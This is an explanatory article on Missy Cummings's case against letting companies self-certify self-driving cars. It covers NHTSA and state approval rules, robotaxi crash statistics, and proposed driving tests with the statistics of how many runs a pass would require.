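# Missy Cummings's case against letting companies certify their own self-driving cars

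## Who approves a self-driving car in the United States, and who is Missy Cummings?

Mary "Missy" Cummings is an American engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot. She is also a former safety adviser to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that sets vehicle safety standards, investigates defects and oversees recalls. She argues that companies should not be the ones to declare their own self-driving cars safe. She wants federal standards, independent testing before sale, and a test comparable to the vision and driving tests people take to get a license.

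Cummings criticizes self-certification, the US system in which a manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets federal safety standards, with no government approval before sale. The system also applies to ordinary cars, but the dispute is mostly about cars with an automated driving system, which is hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions, so that no human driver has to take over. The robotaxis that carry passengers in Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin work this way. Driver assistance features, by contrast, steer, brake or accelerate while a human driver remains responsible.

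### From standard to recall

The process begins with the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), the binding US rules on vehicle equipment and crash protection, which NHTSA writes. According to James C. Owens, who led the agency when he described the system around January 2021, the law requires each standard to meet a clear safety need, be practicable, and include objective test procedures that anyone with the means could repeat on the same vehicle.

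The manufacturer then determines whether its vehicle meets every standard that applies, certifies that it does, and starts selling it. Nobody in government has to see the car or the test data first. Owens contrasted this with the many countries where a public authority issues a permit before sale.

NHTSA acts afterward, if at all. Manufacturers, owners, dealers or the police may report a problem to the agency, which chooses whether to pursue it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). NHTSA can demand information, obtain equipment to test, and open an investigation, which generally takes 4 to 18 months. If it finds that a vehicle breaks a standard or has a safety defect, it can require a recall. The manufacturer must then notify owners and pay for the repair or a replacement. Manufacturers can also start a recall on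 their own. The repair for driving software is sometimes an over-the-air update, so a recalled robotaxi may not need to go to a workshop.

Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, is the clearest recent case. Tesla certified the car itself and began offering rides in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026. NHTSA opened an audit dated the same day. Its one-page opening document, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), estimates the number of vehicles at 1,000. The agency is asking, among other things, how far Tesla relied on deciding that certain standards do not apply to the Cybercab. The braking standard, for instance, requires service brakes to be "activated by means of a foot control", which the Cybercab does not have.

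The public has learned very little from the audit so far. Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, reported that NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests to answer under oath. Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until October 30. The public version of its reply is a single sentence marking the whole file as confidential business information. By then the cars had been in commercial service for almost two months. Regulators open such audits only when they suspect that a certification breaks the rules, according to Condon (2026), in *Federal regulators are investigating Musk’s new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch*.

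A company needs federal permission first only when it seeks an exemption for a car that cannot meet a standard. An exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Before granting one, NHTSA must publish the petition, invite public comment and make specific findings, according to the agency's notice in the Federal Register. One possible ground is that the car is at least as safe overall as a car that complies. Zoox, a rival robotaxi company, self-certified its own cab without a steering wheel and drew a federal probe about three years ago, as Condon recounts. It later petitioned for an exemption, and NHTSA approved the petition in July 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*.

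### No federal standard for driving skill

The federal standards cover crash avoidance equipment, protection in a crash and safety after one, with rules for parts such as brake hoses, mirrors, seat belts, airbags and steering columns. None sets a level of driving skill that a car must reach. Most driverless taxis to date comply by keeping the conventional controls, the Congressional Research Service notes. A company can therefore certify such a car without showing the federal government any evidence of how well its software drives. Jason Levine of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, pointed out years ago in Axios' *The case for certifying AVs before they take to the road* that there was no performance standard for automated driving to certify against.

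That was still true in early December 2026, despite a busy year of rulemaking. When NHTSA announced the Cybercab audit, it counted eight rules in progress, including ones on brake pedals, windshield wipers, lighting and rearview mirrors. Most of this work removes or rewrites requirements that assume a person at the wheel. *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (Carter, 2026) describes the October proposals, which are also about equipment. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service listed only one final rule for automated vehicles, a 2022 rule that adapts the crash protection standards.

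The closest thing to a driving requirement is the 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking, which covers only a small part of driving. It will require new cars to brake for a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 90 miles per hour and for a pedestrian at up to 45. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

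NHTSA is considering a broader standard. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that the agency wants to identify "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, develop tests to measure them, and finish the work before President Trump's term ends (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). The federal rulemaking agenda on the Office of Management and Budget website lists the project at the pre-rule stage, with a first request for comments due in October 2026. The planned tests would cover, among other things, the areas in which the system would be the sole driver.

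Such a standard would answer only half of Cummings's complaint. She wants federal driving tests without self-certification, but the two are compatible. Morrison says the aim is for a manufacturer to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle meets the requirements, which means the manufacturer would still certify it. The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), likewise told NHTSA that the law calls for objective, measurable standards so that companies can determine compliance for themselves.

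Federal law does cover bad driving by software. Owens stressed that no vehicle may present an "unreasonable risk to safety", whether or not a specific standard covers the part in question, and NHTSA can treat dangerous driving behavior as a defect. Since 2021 the agency has also required companies to report crashes in which an automated system, or certain driver-assistance systems, was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. But its power over defects does not set a minimum standard that a car must meet before it carries anyone.

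Two Tesla cases show how this works. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition alleging that Tesla robotaxis speed past schools, with three links to video footage as evidence. The agency opened the file in October to decide whether to grant the petition, so the allegation is still unproven. In March 2026, Newsday reported, NHTSA escalated an investigation begun in 2024 into Tesla driver-assistance software that failed to warn drivers promptly in fog and other poor conditions, and was examining nine crashes. In both cases, the agency is studying conduct on public roads that a driving test might have caught earlier, though it is less clear whether a practical test would have done so.

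Owens defended the absence of a driving standard by arguing that automated driving was too immature to regulate and that a premature rule could do harm. He cited early airbags, which NHTSA mandated before it understood them well, and which killed or seriously injured people who sat too close to the steering wheel. The analogy has some merit, but his description of the technology as "still far from its endpoint" is less convincing now that companies sell driverless rides in several cities.

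### Washington regulates the car, the states regulate its use

When a human drives, NHTSA sets standards for the vehicle, while the state licenses the driver and writes and enforces the traffic laws. Federal law also limits a state's power to set its own vehicle safety standards. An automated driving system is both vehicle and driver, so it isn't obvious who should examine its driving.

By June 2026, 43 states had passed some law on automated vehicles, but their requirements vary. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compares ten jurisdictions as of January 2026. Among the least strict, Georgia and North Carolina require little beyond registration, insurance and compliance with existing law. Arizona and Washington also require paperwork, such as a plan for dealing with the police, but issue no permit.

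California runs the most demanding program of the ten. Before a company can sell rides, it needs permits from both the Department of Motor Vehicles, which deals with the vehicle and its technology, and the Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the passenger service. Testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment require separate permits. To deploy, a company must already have tested on California roads and must document the conditions in which its system can operate and its plans for collisions and passenger safety. It must then report regularly to the state, including on collisions and, once a year, on disengagements, the occasions when the automated system stopped driving. The company must also go back to the regulator for any material change, such as an extension of the operating conditions.

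Pennsylvania is harder to classify. Ahsan and colleagues place it among the permit states, but their detailed table lists its model as self-certification with elaborate guidelines. The labels are partly compatible because the state transportation department issues an approval, but much of what it publishes is guidance, and the main evidence is a safety management plan that the company writes, plus insurance. The approval lasts indefinitely unless something material changes, such as a move to driverless operation. Companies must report crashes within six hours.

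Texas did not require a permit for driverless cars until September 2025. Its Department of Motor Vehicles now requires safety documentation, insurance, a recording device, information for emergency services and compliance with the FMVSS before it authorizes one. The state does not define where or when a car may drive, and it bars cities from regulating driverless vehicles. If a car endangers the public, the state can suspend its authorization after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. The arrangement is somewhat circular for the Cybercab, because Texas requires compliance with the federal standards and the evidence of compliance is Tesla's own certificate, which NHTSA is now auditing.

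Ahsan and colleagues list the evidence for these three states as documents, insurance, equipment and, in California, road testing by the company. None of the lists includes a state-run driving exam like the one people take to get a license.

### Type certification and type approval

Arguments about self-certification often refer to two other systems. The first is type certification, in which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design before any aircraft built to it may enter service. The manufacturer has to show that the design meets the FAA's safety requirements, and the FAA makes the final decision.

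The European counterpart is type approval, in which a public authority approves a vehicle type before the manufacturer may sell it. For automated driving, Ahsan and colleagues describe required tests of lane keeping, obstacle avoidance and emergency braking, with evidence from closed courses, public roads and simulation. They call type approval the most mature system they reviewed, but say it is slow to update.

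### Cummings's career and interests

Cummings came to cars from aviation. She served in the Navy from 1988 to 1999 and was one of its first female fighter pilots. Her first jet, the A-4, gave her direct control over the surfaces that steer the aircraft, but in the F/A-18 a computer interpreted her stick movements and controlled those surfaces. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), she recalled that one person a month died on average during her three years on the F/A-18, and she attributed all of the deaths to problems between human and machine. This is her recollection and diagnosis, not an official accident count. Airliners were also crashing in that period after pilots and autopilots worked against each other, and she went back to university to study why such failures happened.

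Cummings earned a doctorate in systems engineering in 2004, then taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and at Duke University, where she ran a laboratory on humans and autonomy. She has also taught at George Mason University, where she directs the autonomy and robotics center. Much of her research is about what happens to people who supervise machines. In one simulator study, her team measured participants' brain activity over four hours of driving and found that, on average, it dropped after about 20 minutes, even when they were in control of the car.

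In October 2021 NHTSA named Cummings senior adviser for safety, a temporary assignment she held until about January 2023. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, accused her of bias against the company, whose reliance on cameras she had publicly criticized. Pete Buttigieg, then transportation secretary, defended the appointment. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the separate board that investigates transport accidents, thought the attacks on her by Tesla's supporters were a calculated distraction from safety problems.

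Her critics could point to a concrete interest. From 2018 to 2021 Cummings sat on the board of Veoneer, a supplier of automotive safety technology, and held its shares, so she had a financial stake in another company in the field when she made some of her criticisms of Tesla. She resigned and sold all her shares in October 2021, before starting at NHTSA. In January 2022 the agency also required her to recuse herself from anything to do with Tesla, and the recusal covered most of her time there.

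Her other interests bear more directly on the argument about approval. She has done paid work for California, the state with the most demanding permit program, and has worked as an expert witness, paid by one side of a lawsuit. Readers can verify for themselves that no federal standard measures driving skill, but her interpretations of particular crashes and companies' conduct call for more caution.

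## Why does Cummings say companies should not certify their own systems?

Cummings testified before the Senate Commerce Committee on March 15, 2016, alongside executives from Google, General Motors, Delphi and Lyft. In her written testimony, *Hands Off* (Cummings, 2016), she called self-driving cars "absolutely not ready for widespread deployment". Google had advertised two million miles without an accident, and she pointed out that New York's taxis cover that distance in a day and a half. She wanted no certification until manufacturers disclosed how they tested their cars and published the data for outside experts to check. *Self-driving cars are 'absolutely not' ready for deployment* (Lowy, 2016) reports that no other witness would say that the government should set minimum standards on privacy and hacking.

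According to Duke Today's *Technological, Regulatory Innovation Needed to Ensure Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Research*, Cummings briefed congressional staff in April 2018, soon after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and called for a consortium of academics, officials and companies to set standards. That September, she compared certifying a self-driving car to giving a person a driving test. She told Martin (2018), in *When Will Autonomous Vehicles be Safe Enough*, that nobody certifies a driver's brain "cell by cell" and that the examiner instead watches how the person performs. In 2023, after her time at NHTSA, she wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that companies "should not be left to police themselves".

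By early 2025 she was rejecting self-certification outright for safety-critical AI. She did so on a podcast, and Center for Auto Safety's *Missy Cummings* is a machine-made transcript that the publisher warns may be inaccurate, so only the gist of her remarks there is reliable. Her argument by then had five parts:

1. Nobody has defined "safe enough", so a company has nothing to certify against.
2. The neural networks that interpret what a car sees fail unpredictably, so a developer's confidence in them is weak evidence.
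3. Companies under commercial pressure have reason to test too little.
4. Recalls act only after harm.
5. The government lacks the staff to challenge what companies claim.

### What counts as safe enough?

In the 2018 interview, Cummings said a reliable 10% improvement over human drivers would satisfy her, but then said nobody yet knew how to define safety for self-driving cars. On the 2025 podcast, she said the definition shifts as new kinds of failure appear.

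She is right about the law, since no federal standard sets a level of driving skill. But according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), everyone agrees that a self-driving car should outperform a human driver, and the difficulty is proving it when companies report their data inconsistently. The industry has also written its own safety standards, and Koopman (2023), an engineer who testified to Congress, urged lawmakers to make companies follow them.

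The lack of a binding definition is also a poor argument against self-certification in particular, because a government examiner would have nothing to test against either. If NHTSA wrote a good standard, a company could in principle run the test itself, so Cummings's case for an outside examiner has to rest on her other claims.

### The 2024 crash figures

Cummings has tried to measure robotaxis against human drivers herself. In 2024, Cummings and Bauchwitz, in *Identifying Research Gaps through Self-Driving Car Data Analysis*, matched crash reports sent to NHTSA with California records and federal mileage data. They covered three companies in California from December 2021 to November 2023. Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025) gives the results:

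| Drivers | Crashes per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| Average human, non-interstate roads | 224 |
| Waymo | about 1,000 |
| Ride-hail drivers (such as Uber and Lyft) | nearly 1,400 |
| Cruise | up to 3,000 |
| Zoox | up to 4,000 |

The differences were not statistically significant, because the robotaxis had driven so little. Cummings told Land Line that Waymo was at best "on par with rideshare drivers", whom she considers four to six times as dangerous as the average driver. On the podcast, she blamed much of the rideshare drivers' risk on the apps, which make them keep checking their phones.

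Uneven reporting is a bigger problem for the comparison than sample size. Robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact at the time, while people leave more than half of their crashes unreported. To address this, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the accounts of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22% of them. The share was 18% for Waymo, 19% for Zoox and 35% for Cruise.

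If those shares also hold for Cummings's sample, Waymo's rate drops from 1,000 to about 180, below her own figure for the average human, while Cruise's would still be about 1,060 and Zoox's about 760. This calculation is rough because the two samples differ in place and period, and it assumes that her count included minor contacts. But it suggests that her warning was much better supported for Cruise and Zoox than for Waymo. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), which covered only San Francisco, also put Cruise's crash rate well above the human benchmark, though its sample was small.

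### Waymo's record since then

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its published rates work out to about 182 injury crashes, compared with 1,023 for the human drivers, and roughly 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, compared with 58.

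Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA and human drivers' crashes from police records, leaving out freeways. It then raises the human rate in two ways, by giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most and by allowing for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report. Without the second adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be large, at about 74%. The company's slogan, "more than 10 times safer", is accurate for serious crashes but not for all injury crashes, where the human rate is between five and six times Waymo's.

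The best independent check on Waymo's figures is by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers. They studied Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, up to the end of 2024, and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers. Their benchmark for human drivers was 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, far below the 3.77 that Waymo used, and they also counted fewer injury crashes for Waymo than the company did. The two methods still give almost the same percentage, which makes it less likely that Waymo's choice of benchmark produced the result.

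The check is not fully independent, because the mileage comes from Waymo. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the police-reportable crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. The results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 3% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Teoh and colleagues add that having a lower crash rate than humans does not make a fleet "safe", because the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

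A 2026 report from Hunter College in New York reached the opposite conclusion, putting Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of the city's ride-hail drivers. The newsletter Changing Lanes objects that a third of the statistical case comes from one crash, in which a human driving a Tesla at 98 miles per hour hit a line of stopped cars, one of which then bumped a Waymo. With so few crashes, including or excluding that one changes the ratio a great deal.

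Waymo's competitors do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot work out how often their cars crash, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). These companies have still not met Cummings's 2016 demand for open data.

### How many miles are enough?

In 2016 Cummings cited a RAND Corporation estimate that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were as safe as human drivers. On the 2025 podcast she put the requirement at 250 million miles or more and said a definitive comparison was years away.

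The estimate follows from human drivers' rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drove 275 million miles would have about three deaths on average (1.09 × 2.75 ≈ 3). If deaths occur independently, the chance of having none is e⁻³, or about 5%. If a fleet covers that distance without a death, we can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that its death rate is below that of human drivers. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

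Waymo had not quite reached 275 million miles by June 2026, and someone died in the Tesla crash. Whether that death should count against Waymo is debatable, but either way the company can't yet show by this test that its cars kill fewer people.

Injury crashes are far more common, so measuring their rate takes far fewer miles. At Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 per million miles, the same calculation requires only about 800,000 miles without an injury crash. A real fleet will have some, but a large difference from the benchmark still shows up quickly. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) made this point when the company had 6.1 million miles of supervised driving. In the IIHS sample, Waymo had 14 known injury crashes in 50 million miles, compared with about 75 expected at the human rate.

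Those 50 million miles were already complete when Cummings spoke. She was right that nobody could yet compare deaths, but too pessimistic about injuries, because there had been enough driving to compare them and only an outside analysis was missing. That analysis came about 18 months later, and Waymo passed her 250-million-mile mark in roughly the same time.

### Unpredictable failures and phantom braking

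A neural network learns from labeled examples instead of following written rules, and Cummings argues that no set of examples can cover everything a car will encounter. She told the congressional staff in 2018 that a few stickers could make a car read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Other researchers describe the same weakness. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) gives the example of a network that mistook a monkey for a person after someone pasted a guitar over the image. It also warns that a network may detect an object in one video frame and lose it in the next, even though the scene has hardly changed.

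Her best example from the road is a Cruise car that ran into the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. The car's software estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and rejected data from its laser sensors, which had located the bus correctly. Many experts had thought such a crash was nearly impossible for a car with several kinds of sensors.

Cummings stresses phantom braking most, a failure in which a car brakes for an obstacle that is not there. In nearly half of the 200-odd crashes in the 2024 paper, another vehicle hit the robotaxi from behind, about twice the share among human drivers. According to Land Line, about half of the crashes involved a car detecting something that did not exist, and only 10% involved a failure to detect a real object.

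But a larger share of rear-end crashes does not mean a higher rate of them. Cummings wrote in IEEE Spectrum that self-driving cars had roughly twice the human rate of rear-end collisions, but Waymo's later record does not match this. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often per mile than they hit human-driven ones, with a plausible range from 65% less to 3% more. In Waymo's own data, front-to-rear injury crashes are down 48%, while injury crashes at intersections are down 96%. Front-to-rear crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, largely because other types have fallen further.

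Phantom braking could still be one reason why they have fallen least. The crash reports are not enough to confirm this or rule it out, because they often lack detail. In 58% of the 736 crashes, the automated vehicle was already standing still, and it may have stopped for a red light or for no reason.

Cummings and Waymo now agree that self-driving cars need more than cameras. Cummings calls driving by vision alone "a non-starter" in her undated slides, *Are We There Yet*, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes additional types of sensor as indispensable. Tesla, by contrast, relies on cameras.

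Waymo's results show that a car built on brittle components can still have a low crash rate, but not that its engineers can predict the next failure. The bus crash is good evidence that engineers sometimes can't. An outside examiner would have trouble predicting it too, so this part of Cummings's argument is a stronger case for more testing than for having someone outside the company do it.

### Commercial pressure

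Cummings wrote in 2023 that without regulation and clear standards, companies "will cut corners" to reach the market quickly. On the podcast she added that Alphabet was pressing its subsidiary Waymo to stop losing money. Her argument is mostly about incentives. The crashes she lists in the article are evidence of faulty software, but they don't show that a company skipped a test it knew it should run.

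Cruise is a better example. In October 2023, one of its robotaxis hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its initial account and later paid a criminal fine. Although the omission concerned honesty rather than testing, self-certification depends on a manufacturer being honest about what it knows.

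Companies also have strong reasons to be careful. Teoh and colleagues note that a single notorious crash ended Uber's driverless program, and another ended Cruise's. Cummings told Land Line that any massive accident would hurt the whole industry, and that a company might do better to come second or third to market than first. Waymo publishes its mileage, though no federal rule requires it to. But incentives evidently don't affect every company the same way, and regulators who rely on each company's own declaration can't easily tell careful companies from careless ones.

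### Do recalls come too late?

Waymo's difficulties in 2026 are a good test of Cummings's complaint about recalls. By the summer, Waymo had recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway driving after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, according to Transport Topics (2026). Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, which human drivers commonly encounter, as they do construction zones.

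Transport Topics attributes the recall and the suspension to the driving itself, not to an injury. Dangerous driving can prompt a recall before it hurts anyone, so "only after harm" is too strong. The public is still exposed to the danger before the recall. The school bus failures are stronger evidence for Cummings's case because the cars repeated them. On the podcast, she had complained of a loop in which a company announces a software update and asks for another chance.

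Morrison, the head of NHTSA, argues in Autonomy Global's *Driving Autonomy, Defending Stability* that the federal approach is a strength because it lets companies deploy new technology unless it proves unsafe, while regulators keep broad recall powers. Waymo's injury figures give his argument some support. If Waymo's estimate is right, its cars had avoided 841 injury crashes by June 2026, and some of those crashes would have happened during a long wait for approval.

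Some of Cummings's 2016 complaints are now out of date. She said then that companies were not ready to take humans out of the driver's seat, and Waymo has since done so on a large scale. Rain is also no longer a general obstacle. Teoh and colleagues found that similarly small shares of Waymo's and human drivers' crashes happened on wet roads, though they could not compare the risk because they had no data on miles driven in different weather.

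Standing water is still a problem. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) links to a report that Waymo suspended service in Atlanta because its cars had trouble with floods. Waymo's published data come from Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta, so snow remains largely untested. Cummings's doubt that the cars could follow a police officer's directions is harder to settle. Fischer's *Green Lights and Red Flags* (2026) reports NHTSA's warning that driverless vehicles interfere with emergency operations, but that does not establish that they misread gestures. Crash statistics are of little use for assessing her warnings about hacking.

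### Who in government could check?

Cummings's oldest argument is about staffing. In 2016 she reminded senators she had told them two years earlier that the government had too few people who understood complex automated systems. She has been less consistent about NHTSA's legal powers. Duke Today reported in April 2018 that she thought the agency lacked a mandate to write rules with industry, but in September she told Martin that it had the authority to require testing and was not using it.

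The shortage seems to have become worse. A speaker critical of the Trump administration said, in a transcript published by the Senate Commerce Committee, that NHTSA had lost 25% of its employees, that its automation office was at one point down to four people, and that the agency opened 41% fewer recall investigations in 2025 than in 2024.

This is strong evidence that NHTSA would struggle to challenge a company's claims, but it also poses a problem for her remedy, because approving every system before sale would take more expertise than investigating the few that go wrong. She acknowledged the difficulty in 2016, when she said it was unclear whether any agency could provide the leadership she wanted. Her proposals since then include better pay, government staff placed in university laboratories, and partnerships in which NHTSA directs the work and outside experts do much of it. The IIHS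 study shows that capable outsiders exist, but its three authors had to sort through 977 incidents by hand, and they call that method unsustainable as fleets grow.

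## What would a vision or driving test for a self-driving car involve?

Cummings bases her proposal on the comparison with human driving tests that she made to Martin in 2018. She wanted tests of how a car performs that would still work when companies changed how they write software. Examiners would not need to understand the car's neural network, which would slightly ease the government's shortage of experts.

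One weakness of the analogy is that a human driving test can be short because the examiner assumes so much about the applicant. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a University of Maryland thesis, describes the qualification of military pilots as largely a trust process, in which a commanding officer relies on the pilot's judgment in abnormal conditions.

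A teenager who stops for a pedestrian in a dark coat will almost certainly stop for one in a bright vest. An examiner can't assume the same of software. AAA, the American motorists' association, tested automatic emergency braking with a pedestrian dummy. Its *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) reports that high-visibility clothing at night helped some cars avoid the dummy, while detection failed completely in the worst case. Passing a test therefore shows less about a car than about a person, so the car's test has to cover more situations.

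### The static test and the dynamic test

Cummings outlined a two-stage test on the Center for Auto Safety podcast in early 2025 and called it a bare minimum. In the static test, an examiner shows the car's perception software a series of images. If the software classifies them correctly with a fairly high probability, the car moves on to the dynamic test, which measures how well the car detects and responds to objects while it is moving.

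She did not say how many images the software should see, who would choose them, or what score counts as a pass. One of the hosts suggested using mean average precision, a measure from her 2024 paper. It combines the share of the software's detections that are real objects with the share of real objects the software finds. Testers calculate a score for each type of object and average the scores. A good average can hide a poor score for, say, people in wheelchairs, so a regulator would probably want a separate pass mark for each type.

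A computer could run the static test quickly, even with thousands of images. But images test only the cameras. In the Cruise bus crash, the laser sensors located the bus correctly but the software rejected their data, so a car with that fault could have passed.

Her description of the dynamic test was just as brief and didn't specify the speeds, weather, objects or number of runs. As she described it, the test is closer to a vision test in a moving car than to a driving exam, because it doesn't mention merging, yielding or obeying traffic law. It would also need runs on an empty road to catch phantom braking.

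Neither stage covers the people who help the cars from a distance. Cummings told Physics Today that every self-driving car today has remote operators. During a power outage in San Francisco in December, she said, Waymo's cars stopped and blocked traffic while they waited for those operators. A test of one car would not have revealed this problem, because it arose when many cars needed help at once. On the podcast, she said that three decades of military drone operations had shown how to test remote operations, and that a supervisor should always have an emergency stop button.

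### The trials with an inflatable pedestrian

Cummings has since run trials that resemble the dynamic test. Her team drove several recent car models at 40 miles per hour toward an inflatable dummy on a test track, with the automated features on and nobody's hands on the wheel. They repeated the test a couple of hundred times. She told Physics Today that one system on the market "cannot reliably detect a pedestrian".

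That system was driver assistance, not a robotaxi, so the result is not direct evidence about Waymo or Zoox. The interview does not include the system's name, the number of failures or how the runs were divided among the models, so readers cannot tell how often the system missed the dummy.

The trials still matter for public safety because many more people can buy driver assistance than can ride in a robotaxi. But a federal test might not apply to driver assistance. Brooks (2026), testifying to Congress for the Center for Auto Safety, objected that the proposed SELF DRIVE Act would cover only higher levels of automation and leave out systems that rely on a human driver.

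AAA's results also suggest that pedestrian detection is unreliable, though AAA was testing emergency braking. In 2025, the cars avoided the dummy in 60% of night runs, up from none in similar tests in 2019. Each car had six runs and avoided at least one collision, according to Streetsblog USA (2025).

### How many runs would a pass require?

Suppose a car detects the dummy with probability R on each run and the runs are independent. The chance that it detects the dummy on all n runs is Rⁿ. Setting Rⁿ equal to 5% and solving for R gives the reliability that a perfect record supports at 95% confidence. For 200 runs, R is 0.05^(1/200), or about 98.5%, so a car that misses the dummy on 1.5% of runs still has about a 5% chance of a perfect record.

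One of the podcast's hosts proposed a stricter standard of 99.9% reliability at 99% confidence, which he took from military devices that must work the first time. Cummings said she agreed but went straight on to her two stages, so it is unclear whether she would adopt that figure. Meeting that standard would take ln(0.01) / ln(0.999), or about 4,603 runs, without a failure.

| Runs without a failure | Reliability supported at 95% confidence | Reliability supported at 99% confidence |
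|---|---|---|
| 6 | 61% | 46% |
| 36 | 92% | 88% |
| 200 | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| 4,603 | 99.93% | 99.90% |

One failure would raise the requirement from 4,603 runs to about 6,600. At five minutes each, 4,603 runs would take 48 eight-hour days and cover only one kind of situation. Repeating the run with the same dummy on a dry track would mostly show how the car handles that dummy.

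It is also hard to say whether 99.9% is good enough. A car that scored 99.9% would miss one pedestrian in 1,000. Testers would have to put people through the same runs to find out whether human drivers do better.

It takes far fewer runs to show that a car is unsafe than to show that it is safe. If a system fails to detect the dummy 20% of the time, there is an 89% chance that it will fail at least once in ten runs. A short test can therefore help keep bad systems off the road, even though it cannot show that those that pass are very safe.

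### Can a test show that a car is 10% better than a human?

Cummings's first bar for safety, a reliable 10% improvement over human drivers, concerns crashes per mile on real roads, while her two stages measure how well a car detects objects. She did not explain how a score on one would translate into the other. She told Martin that manufacturers, regulators and others should agree on the threshold, and that it should not be permanent.

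Showing that a self-driving fleet is 10% safer than human drivers takes a lot of driving, because crash counts vary by chance. The typical variation is about the square root of the expected number. If human drivers would have had 270 injury crashes over some distance, a fleet would need about 27 fewer, or 10%, before we could be 95% confident that the difference was real. Human drivers would have that many injury crashes in 70 million to 180 million miles, depending on whether we use Waymo's benchmark or the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's. The same test for deaths would take about 25 billion miles. Even over these distances, a fleet that really was 10% better would pass only about half the time.

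So a new company would need to run an enormous supervised fleet to meet the 10% bar on public roads before its first sale. Waymo has cleared the bar for injury crashes by a wide margin, but only after years of carrying passengers. A regulator who wanted to apply the bar before the first sale would have to rely on simulation.

### Henry Liu's driver's test

Henry Liu, who runs Mcity, the University of Michigan's mock town for testing automated vehicles, has made the most detailed attempt to solve these problems. *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans* (Krisher, 2024) reports that he called for a national driver's test in October 2024. His examples were turning left across traffic without a green arrow, stopping at a stop sign, and yielding to a small pedestrian. He thought a company ready for large-scale deployment should find such a test easy, and he was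 open to making it voluntary.

Two years later, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) described a two-part method in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. The first part, the Behavioral Competency Test, examines one skill at a time. For example, to test how a car responds when another cuts in, the testers vary the gap between the cars and the difference in speed. They grade each combination by how hard the tested car must brake, leave out the trivial and impossible cases, and sample the hardest of the rest most densely.

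They then assume that a car that passes one case would also pass similar ones, and they define "similar" more narrowly for harder cases. This lets them claim 95% confidence for a skill after only a few dozen cases. If we instead treated the 36 cut-in cases as unrelated trials, a perfect record would support only 92% reliability.

The assumption is reasonable for gaps and speeds, since a car that can stop in 30 meters can usually stop in 31. AAA's experiment with clothing suggests that it is much less reasonable for vision.

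*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a simulated Mcity. The researchers tested 14 skills with 33 to 99 cases each and ran every case three times. A single collision meant failure. Autoware passed 6 of the 14. When a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, it hit them in 79% of runs, a fault almost any test would catch.

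Autoware crashed in only 2.6% of the unprotected left turn runs, so it would have passed an exam with one such turn, like the one a teenager might take, about 97 times out of 100.

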